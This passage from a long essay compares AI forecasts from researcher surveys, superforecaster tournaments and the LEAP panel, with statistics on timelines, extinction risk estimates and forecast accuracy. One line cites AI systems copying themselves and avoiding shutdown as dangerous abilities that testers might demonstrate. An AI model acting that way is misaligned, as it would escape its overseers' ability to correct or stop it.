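The table is weak evidence that researchers have been far too cautious since 2023, because almost none of the dates predicted in the 2023 round have passed. A task predicted for 2030 can already have arrived early, but it cannot be late until 2030, so any list of misses from that round will at first contain only early arrivals. The 2016 round is a fairer test because several of its dates have passed. Writing code and essays came sooner than that round predicted, while physical tasks and some games came later.

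Robots may have reached this milestone since. By 2025 several companies had shown robots folding clothes, but the milestone also requires folding them as fast as an ordinary shop employee. Even if a robot can do that today, the 2016 forecast was several years too early.

### Revisions between rounds

Forecasts of human-level AI aren't due for decades, but researchers' successive answers can be compared with one another. Grace and colleagues give these dates, including full automation of labor (FAOL):

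| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(Their main text gives 2136 for the 2016 FAOL date instead of 2138.)

The date by which researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months. Some readers infer from the second change that the date will keep moving earlier, so people should plan for a date before 2047. If those readers are right, the researchers made a mistake in 2023, because good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision.

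In symbols, if p is today's probability of an event and p′ is tomorrow's, then

p = expected value of p′

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 40% chance by 2050 and thinks there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough next year that would raise this to 70%. If no breakthrough comes, the probability should fall to 30%, because 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40. Large revisions are fine, but the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, have to balance. A researcher who expects to give 50% next year, whatever happens, should give 50% now.

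The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to dates. Suppose HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and the 50% date is 45 years away. If HLMI has not arrived after six years, the 50% date will still be 45 years away, so it will have moved six years later without any mistake by the forecaster. By this reasoning, the 2016 date of 2061 would have become 2067 by 2022. The 2022 answer was 2060, which reflects slightly more optimism about progress than the one-year change suggests.

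Grace and colleagues compared the dates forecast for 18 tasks with those in the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. We should expect some of this delay for tasks that AI had not managed in the meantime, so the shift alone doesn't show that researchers had been badly overoptimistic. The survey also keeps old tasks whether or not AI has already done them. Because the curves that the analysts fit to the answers begin on the day of the survey, a task that AI had finished in 2021 would still get a future date in 2023.

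The 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys looks smaller when restated as a probability. In 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. In 2023 the combined curve reached 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. A straight line between those two points would give 56% by 2060, and the curve rose faster in the earlier part of that period, so the 2023 figure for 2060 must have been above 56% and was probably about 60%. The curve is so flat that this modest change in probability moved the date by many years.

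The change was real, at least among respondents. Grace and colleagues tested it for those who estimated dates for fixed probabilities and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance. But two surveys give only one revision, which cannot show that researchers habitually revise in the same direction. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and much else appeared between the two rounds, and even researchers who had made the best possible forecast in 2022 might well have changed their minds by late 2023.

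The other evidence is mixed. *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019, and their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the difference was not statistically significant. The FAOL date moved later between 2016 and 2022 before it moved earlier. But dates seem to have moved earlier again in the 2024 ESPAI, and Grace and colleagues note that the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025.

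If later ESPAI rounds keep giving earlier dates, the suspicion that researchers react too slowly will grow. Three revisions in the same direction would still be weak evidence, because that would happen a quarter of the time if each revision were equally likely to go either way. Asking the same people every year for the probability of HLMI by a fixed date, such as 2050, would give more convincing evidence, because it would remove the effects of changing respondents and of the natural tendency of forecast dates to move later as time passes.

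### Older predictions of human-level AI

People were predicting human-level AI long before the ESPAI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions resembled both those of non-experts and earlier ones that had already failed. Experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

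"Twenty years away" is a popular prediction because it is soon enough to be interesting but late enough that few people will remember it. The ESPAI answers don't all fit this pattern. Respondents predicted that HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 38 years away in 2022, and 24 years away in 2023. The 2023 answer is close to the usual 20 years, but those respondents had much better evidence of progress than the people who said "20 years" in the 1970s.

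Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for AI. This is sometimes quoted as proof that experts predict AI no better than anyone else, but most of the dates had not yet arrived, so the study could not measure which group was more accurate. It also collected only predictions that people had chosen to publish, and someone who expects nothing interesting for 100 years is less likely to publish one. An ESPAI invitation at least reaches researchers who would never have volunteered a date.

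The study gives a reason to doubt that expertise helps much in predicting distant dates. Researchers learn from experiments that succeed or fail within months, and nobody has had repeated practice at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The 2016 respondents' success in ranking short-term tasks is compatible with this, because someone can know that AI will write essays before it performs surgery without knowing when it will do either.

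### What milestones can say about extinction

If someone scored the predictions for all 39 milestones and found them very accurate, that would be a reason to trust the researchers' dates for the next few years, but it would hardly help anyone decide whether the 5% median estimate for the chance of extinction is too high or too low.

One difficulty is that the questions require different knowledge. Whether a model can write a payment website depends mainly on technology that respondents work with every day. The risk of extinction from AI also depends on how companies and governments respond, whether safety methods work, and what future systems try to do.

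Small probabilities are also very hard to test. Distinguishing forecasters who say 5% from forecasters who say 1% would take something like 100 comparable events, of which about five should happen if the first group is right and one if the second is. In Levermore's scoring, researchers gave only four tasks a chance below 10%. That is too few to show much about whether researchers' small probabilities are reliable, and the tasks concern AI succeeding at something, not a catastrophe.

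Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well in the short term also forecast well in the long term. Skill seems to carry over somewhat between topics, so forecasters with a good record deserve more trust than those with a bad one. But researchers whose forecasts about mathematics were off by more than 20 years may have misjudged the risk of extinction in the other direction, or not misjudged it at all.

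Between 2022 and 2023, respondents came to expect HLMI much sooner, but their estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not rise. Faster progress might justify a higher estimate, since it leaves less time to make AI safe. Either respondents thought the speed of progress had little to do with the danger, or they answered the two questions without connecting them.

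## Superforecasters compared with AI experts

The ESPAI picks people for their knowledge of AI, but publishing a paper at a good conference is no evidence that someone can predict events. An organiser can instead pick superforecasters, people whose earlier predictions came true unusually often. Several studies have asked superforecasters and AI experts the same questions about AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

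The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, nine in climate and 15 who studied long-run dangers in general.

Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. For dates after 2030, which are too far off to check, they rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers. This took far more effort than the 2023 ESPAI, on which a typical respondent spent 16 minutes.

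In an account written with the Institute, Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
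| Catastrophe from AI | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

AI experts and superforecasters differ more, in relative terms, on the probability of extinction from AI by earlier dates. The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100, 37 times for 2050, and 200 times for 2030.

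The experts' 3% is also the less certain of the two medians. If the 29 AI experts were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true median would run from the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest, covering 13 of the 29 answers. For the 88 superforecasters, it would cover only the middle 20. For extinction from any cause, the top of the interval was about twice the bottom among superforecasters and three times among domain experts. Sampling error of that size is too small to explain the eightfold gap between the medians, but these intervals don't show whether either group is right.

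The superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were lower than the ESPAI's, but they were not low compared with their estimates for other dangers. They put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%, a fifth of their figure for AI. However, they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%. When the organisers asked how to divide extra money or researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, except that superforecasters ended up giving slightly more to nuclear risk when asked to allocate $50 billion from scratch.

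Part of the gap came from different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070:

| Chance of human extinction (median) | 78 superforecasters | 21 to 23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
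| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The assumption raises both groups' estimates, and when the forecast period is extended by a century, the experts' figure is little more than twice the superforecasters'. The top row also puts an upper limit on the chance the superforecasters can have given early AGI. The overall risk must be at least the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the risk if it arrives by then. Someone whose own estimates matched both of the superforecasters' medians for 2100 could therefore have given AGI by 2070 a chance of at most 0.225 ÷ 1, or 22.5%. Group medians need not obey this rule exactly, but the superforecasters' low estimate for early AGI does seem to be one reason they put the risk of extinction so low.

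The teams also disagreed about how hard it would be for AI to kill almost everyone. Sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that an AI would have little reason to pursue the millions of people in remote places, and that people would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI could use many methods, including engineered diseases, might improve itself until it had new ones, and might need to succeed only once. The sceptics' arguments are much stronger against extinction, for which the tournament set a limit of 5,000 survivors, than against permanent loss of control. The ESPAI's extinction question covers both, so the tournament's figures don't show that the ESPAI's 5% is too high.

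### How people got into each group

The organisers looked for experts by contacting existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and independent analysts chose those with the most expertise, based on their publications and work history. This screened out people who knew little but could not bring in knowledgeable people who had never applied.

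People who volunteer to spend months discussing existential risk probably take it more seriously than the average machine learning researcher. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. The organisers acknowledged that their experts were not a representative sample.

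Nuclear specialists gave human extinction from nuclear weapons a 0.55% chance by 2100, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure. The ratio for AI is nearly the same. If AI experts were more worried only because they understood something special about AI, nuclear experts would have no reason to differ from superforecasters by a similar factor. An explanation that would cover both fields is that people choose to study a danger because they think it is serious. With only 12 nuclear specialists, though, the similar ratios could be a coincidence.

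The two groups also dropped out of the tournament at different rates, 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Forecasting tournaments are a hobby for many superforecasters, but it is unusual for an academic to spend four months of spare time on one. Some readers of the results have suggested that the experts who joined were unusually open to strange ideas, and that this trait also makes people more receptive to arguments about AI extinction, but nobody has tested this.

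Although the tournament recruited its AI experts from a worried community, they did not give higher numbers than the ESPAI's respondents. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the ESPAI's question with a 100-year limit, asked a year later, had a median of 5%. The comparison is loose because the ESPAI's question covers a broader event.

The superforecasters were selected differently. Murphy and colleagues explain that most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Most questions on both were about geopolitics. Luck helps anyone who finishes in the top 2% in one year, but later research on the IARPA tournament found that superforecasters kept performing well in the following years, so most must have had skill.

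It is less clear whether that skill carries over to AI. Hadshar notes that evidence for it is limited in technical subjects, over long periods and for unprecedented events. A good habit on political questions is to start with how often such events happen and adjust only a little, since most governments do not fall in a given year and most disputed borders stay where they are. The same habit could badly mislead a forecaster about a technology that improves severalfold every year.

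Among both superforecasters and AI experts, people who were better at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth of their group on this measure, and 0.24% among the five AI experts in the top fifth of theirs. This is a reason to believe the lower numbers if people who are good at predicting opinions also tend to be good at predicting events. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. The superforecasters knew one another, and a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts would have that advantage even if it had no special insight into the future.

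### Why debate did not bring them together

The tournament gave people money and time to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when nobody can embarrass them by checking the answer. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and expected other people's long-range estimates to be higher than they were.

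Only part of this evidence is convincing. Someone who thinks today's systems are harmless but much more capable ones will be deadly would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Overestimating how many others agree is harder to excuse, because people who do so have probably not listened to those others very well.

There were also practical reasons. Participants have said that they were tired by the time superforecasters and experts began to exchange arguments, that they were not required to take part in the discussion, and that comment threads were a poor place to settle such a complicated disagreement.

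In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more contact between them. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people sceptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it read background material and argued online and in video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism community had recommended them.

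The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

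The disagreement is hard to blame on laziness or misunderstanding. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

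The groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how fast. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans wiped out many large animals. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%.

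Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would show that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. By their own estimates, most of the disagreement would remain whatever happened by 2030.

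A small study from 2025 shows the same split more sharply. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, worked with the Institute to survey ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting. Both groups estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the two groups nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5% and 18%.

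Participants then estimated the probability of extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when they assumed that AI progress would be three or even ten times as fast. With 18 participants, the exact figures mean little, but knowing more about AI research seems unlikely to settle a dispute about how quickly power stations, governments and armies can change.

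### Thirty-eight questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Well-educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Among the other groups, the most and least accurate differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

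Participants were more accurate than the public, but individually they failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that it beat extending the trend.

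On AI, however, the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts, and both groups expected too little. The table gives the probability each group assigned to four results that AI systems achieved. Three are scores on standard tests, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, achieved in July 2025. The Brier scores treat each result as a yes-or-no event that occurred.

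| AI result | Superforecasters | Brier score | AI experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

For example, the superforecasters' score for the Olympiad is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. Both averages are far worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

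That benchmark is slightly unfair here. The test questions asked for a score, so the event of reaching a particular score was defined only once the result was known. If the percentages are the chances of doing at least as well as AI actually did, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's figures would spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions, giving an average Brier score of about 0.33. The experts' 0.58 still looks poor compared with that, and the superforecasters' 0.82 looks very poor.

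How strongly this favours the experts depends on how independent the four results are. The experts' probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, so a forecaster who underestimated that would have got all of them wrong. If we treat them as a single event and use the average probabilities in the bottom row, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between, and probably closer to the lower figure.

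Experts do not always forecast their own subjects better than superforecasters do, as two climate questions show. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

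Experts in AI and green technology both expected more technological progress in their fields than superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate about AI, which progressed quickly, but less accurate about green technology, which did not. People may enter a technical field partly because they believe it is about to achieve something. If so, anyone who judges experts only by fields that happened to progress quickly will overrate their forecasting ability.

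The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

This result rules out a strong link better than a weak one, because 38 questions are a rough measure of anyone's skill. Noise in a measurement shrinks a correlation according to the formula

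observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation of 0.15 is about the smallest that would count as statistically significant. So the accuracy results give no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or the reverse, and they would probably have missed a modest reason if there was one.

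### A panel with monthly questions

LEAP, the Institute's repeated survey, avoids some of the tournament's recruitment problems. Murphy and colleagues write that they sought out prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists and well-known economists. The organisers did not rely on volunteers interested in existential risk. The panel has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

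LEAP surveys its panel every month and plans to continue until 2028. Panelists usually give a range as well as a central forecast, and explain their reasoning in writing. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 82% of the panel's experts (277) and nearly all of its superforecasters (58) took part in the second round. The experts' response rate was more than five times that of the 2023 ESPAI, but it excludes people who declined to join the panel.

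At first, LEAP's results resembled the tournament's, though the differences were small. Experts and superforecasters agreed on most questions in 2025, and where they disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026 that had changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers from the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May:

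| Median forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Year this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The last two rows use METR's measure of AI ability, which is how long a human expert would need for the longest software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate.

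AGI here means a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a highly skilled professional, at no more than five times the cost. The dates in the second row apply only if the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists. With an 80% chance of that agreement, the experts' median of 2050 means a 40% overall chance by 2050. Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is probably around 2057, since they put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065. The ESPAI's 2047 date for HLMI has no such condition and includes physical work, so the experts on this panel appear more cautious than the ESPAI's respondents were in 2023.

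Differences in who answered do not fully explain the change among superforecasters. In summer 2025, LEAP had asked the same panelists how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technologies' effects. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

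In spring 2026, the superforecasters rated AI's overall importance almost exactly as highly as the experts had nine months earlier. If AI turns out to be as important as both groups now think, the experts recognized this a little sooner. But the superforecasters revised their estimates twice as much, which fits their reputation for changing their minds when the evidence changes. They came to expect specific abilities earlier than the experts did, though they still rated AI's overall importance slightly lower.

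The superforecasters expected faster progress but were still optimistic about its effects. Almost 70% of them predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. This fits the pattern in the adversarial collaboration and the METR study, where the groups could agree about AI's future capabilities and still disagree about its effects on the world.

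The superforecasters' old extinction estimate also needs updating. In LEAP, superforecasters now give roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. In 2022, they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI existed by 2070. Together, these figures imply a risk of at least 0.4%, nearly twice the 0.225% that the same 2022 participants gave after the tournament. This calculation is rough because LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than the 2022 one, and the two groups of superforecasters may not be the same people. It suggests that faster progress alone should raise their estimate somewhat, but not to the experts' 3%.

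### Forecasts overtaken within months

LEAP's panelists know that their forecasts will be checked, and some were checked quickly. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, matching the forecast for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. However, the set contained only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% was about three problems.

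The forecasts for METR's measure followed the same pattern. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that a model could complete with 80% success took a human expert 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could complete tasks that take an expert 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other groups' medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours.

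The panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems can be scored provisionally, because Claude gave substantial help with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported in November 2026. If the organisers resolve the question on the basis of that proof, the median expert's 60% will earn a respectable Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, for scores below 0.04, and another quarter gave less than 30%, for scores above 0.49. However, the question ran until 2040, and experts who gave 60% for a period of 15 years can hardly have expected the event in the second year, so the score understates their surprise.

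All three forecasts look too cautious, but as with the ESPAI's milestones, events that happen earlier than forecast are observed before those that happen later. An overall score would be more useful than a few striking examples, especially if it separated experts from superforecasters, but the Institute does not seem to have published one for the panel's first year.

In February 2026, a later round of LEAP reported predictions about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, the company that awards the title of superforecaster, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Institute's summary made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about this than the full report did. The company argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. It may be right, but it would also lose business if AI could do the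 job alone.

In biology, superforecasters and experts erred in the same direction. The Institute also ran a 2025 panel on whether language models could help people cause an epidemic, and AI systems crossed one of the panel's capability thresholds years before most participants expected. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, says the superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much models could help. The forecast depended on how fast AI was improving, and neither expertise in biology nor a good record of forecasting elections helps much in predicting that.

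### Forecasters who were already worried

A third way to find forecasters is to let anyone interested take part. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its readers to predict what would happen in 2025. The 421 people who did so would be a very poor sample of expert opinion. According to Epoch AI, most were fairly new to the field, half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

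Its short-term forecasts were nevertheless quite good:

| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
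| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was very far off. The starting values for three of the benchmarks include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open, so early respondents saw lower starting values. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, even though the respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else. They also greatly overestimated how worried the public would become, perhaps because they were so worried themselves.

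Their forecasts about risk were no better than guesses. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for the models' ability to act on their own, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks from medium to high. All three happened, so their average Brier score was (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or about 0.26. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25, and lower scores are better.

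These results are not directly comparable with the tournament's, because benchmarks are easier to predict one year ahead than three. But they are evidence against the idea that people who are very worried about AI are bad at forecasting it. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were also no more accurate than those who expected it later, which suggests that expecting it soon is not a sign of insight.

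### Choosing by knowledge or by record

An organiser who wants one number for the risk of extinction has to decide how much weight to give each group, and that choice affects the result more than refining the survey would. The ordinary average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% is 1.7%. The geometric mean, which treats a doubling and a halving as equally large changes, is 1.1%. If the organiser pooled all the superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament who answered the AI question, three-quarters of the group would be superforecasters, and the median would be much closer to theirs. The evidence doesn't favour any of these weightings, because neither group was clearly more accurate and accuracy was unrelated to how worried forecasters were.

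A good forecasting record does not by itself lead to a low estimate. Hadshar lists other forecasts from about the same time, including one in which Metaculus users gave AI a 1.9% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, five times the tournament superforecasters' median. Many Metaculus users follow AI closely, which may make them more worried or better informed. Superforecasters share a history and habits as well as a good record, and it is difficult to tell which of these keeps their estimates low.

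The next large batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought he probably would not.

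## Survey designs that would reduce these biases

Better survey design could reduce several of these problems. Statisticians and economists have worked on most of them for decades, usually in surveys about more ordinary subjects. Better design can't settle whether to trust superforecasters or AI experts, however.

### A follow-up sample of non-respondents

The most direct way to learn what non-respondents think is to ask some of them again and try much harder. The organisers draw a small random sample of the people who did not reply, offer them far more money, and combine the two groups in proportion to their shares of everyone invited:

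combined result = share who replied × their result + share who did not × follow-up result

Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, trace this practice back to a 1946 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz.

In the 2023 ESPAI, 15% of those contacted replied, and 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If AI Impacts had then picked 300 non-respondents at random and 240 had answered, the margin of error for that group would have been about 6 percentage points. The median for the field would fall below 5% if the share of non-respondents giving at least a 5% chance were about nine points lower than the share of respondents. A follow-up of this size would have a nearly 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

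It would be less useful for settling close cases. If 120 of the 240 gave at least 5%, the combined share would be 0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × 50% = 51%. The organisers would know that non-respondents were less worried, but the combined share could be anywhere from about 46% to 57%, so the median might still be below 5%.

The 60 people who refused a second time would represent a fifth of all non-respondents, or 17% of everyone invited, so their opinions could change the combined share by at most 17 points. In the actual survey, the missing opinions could change it by up to 85 points.

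At $500 an answer, the follow-up would cost $120,000. The critic "lilly" had proposed inviting 4,000 people at $100 each, which would cost the same if 30% replied. Those 1,200 answers would have a margin of error of less than 3 points, but the bias would remain if worried researchers were still more likely to reply. In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano agreed that a smaller, better-paid survey could be a good way to measure non-response bias. It would work best alongside the ordinary survey, so that the organisers could compare the two sets of answers.

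Nobody knows whether $500 would persuade 80% of reluctant AI researchers, and Grace's experience with $100 is not encouraging. But a shorter questionnaire may matter more than payment. *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a survey of nurses in California and Pennsylvania with response rates of 27% and 39%. The organisers then approached 1,300 of the non-respondents, and 91% answered. Smith attributes this mainly to a shorter questionnaire, but also to the payment.

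A follow-up to the ESPAI could ask only the extinction question, which takes a minute. Since earlier questions can affect later answers, a random group of ordinary respondents should get the short version too. Otherwise, a difference between the follow-up group and ordinary respondents might come from the different questionnaires.

The nurses' answers also show that comparing demographics can't by itself show whether non-respondents would have answered differently. AI Impacts made this kind of comparison in 2023, as did *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* with 399 non-respondents to the 2016 round. In California, 60% of the original nurse respondents had a bachelor's degree, compared with 53% of the follow-up group, yet both groups gave their hospitals the same average rating. In Pennsylvania, the two groups were almost equally educated, but the follow-up group felt slightly more burned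 out.

Follow-up samples make estimates less precise, because a few hundred people represent most of the population. For the hospital ratings, which had no bias to remove, Smith found that combining the samples made the typical error more than four times as large.

Müller and Bostrom followed up by personal email with randomly chosen AI researchers but got only three answers. Their original invitation had already urged people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. Other organisers could easily include the same request.

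### Questions that hide the individual answer

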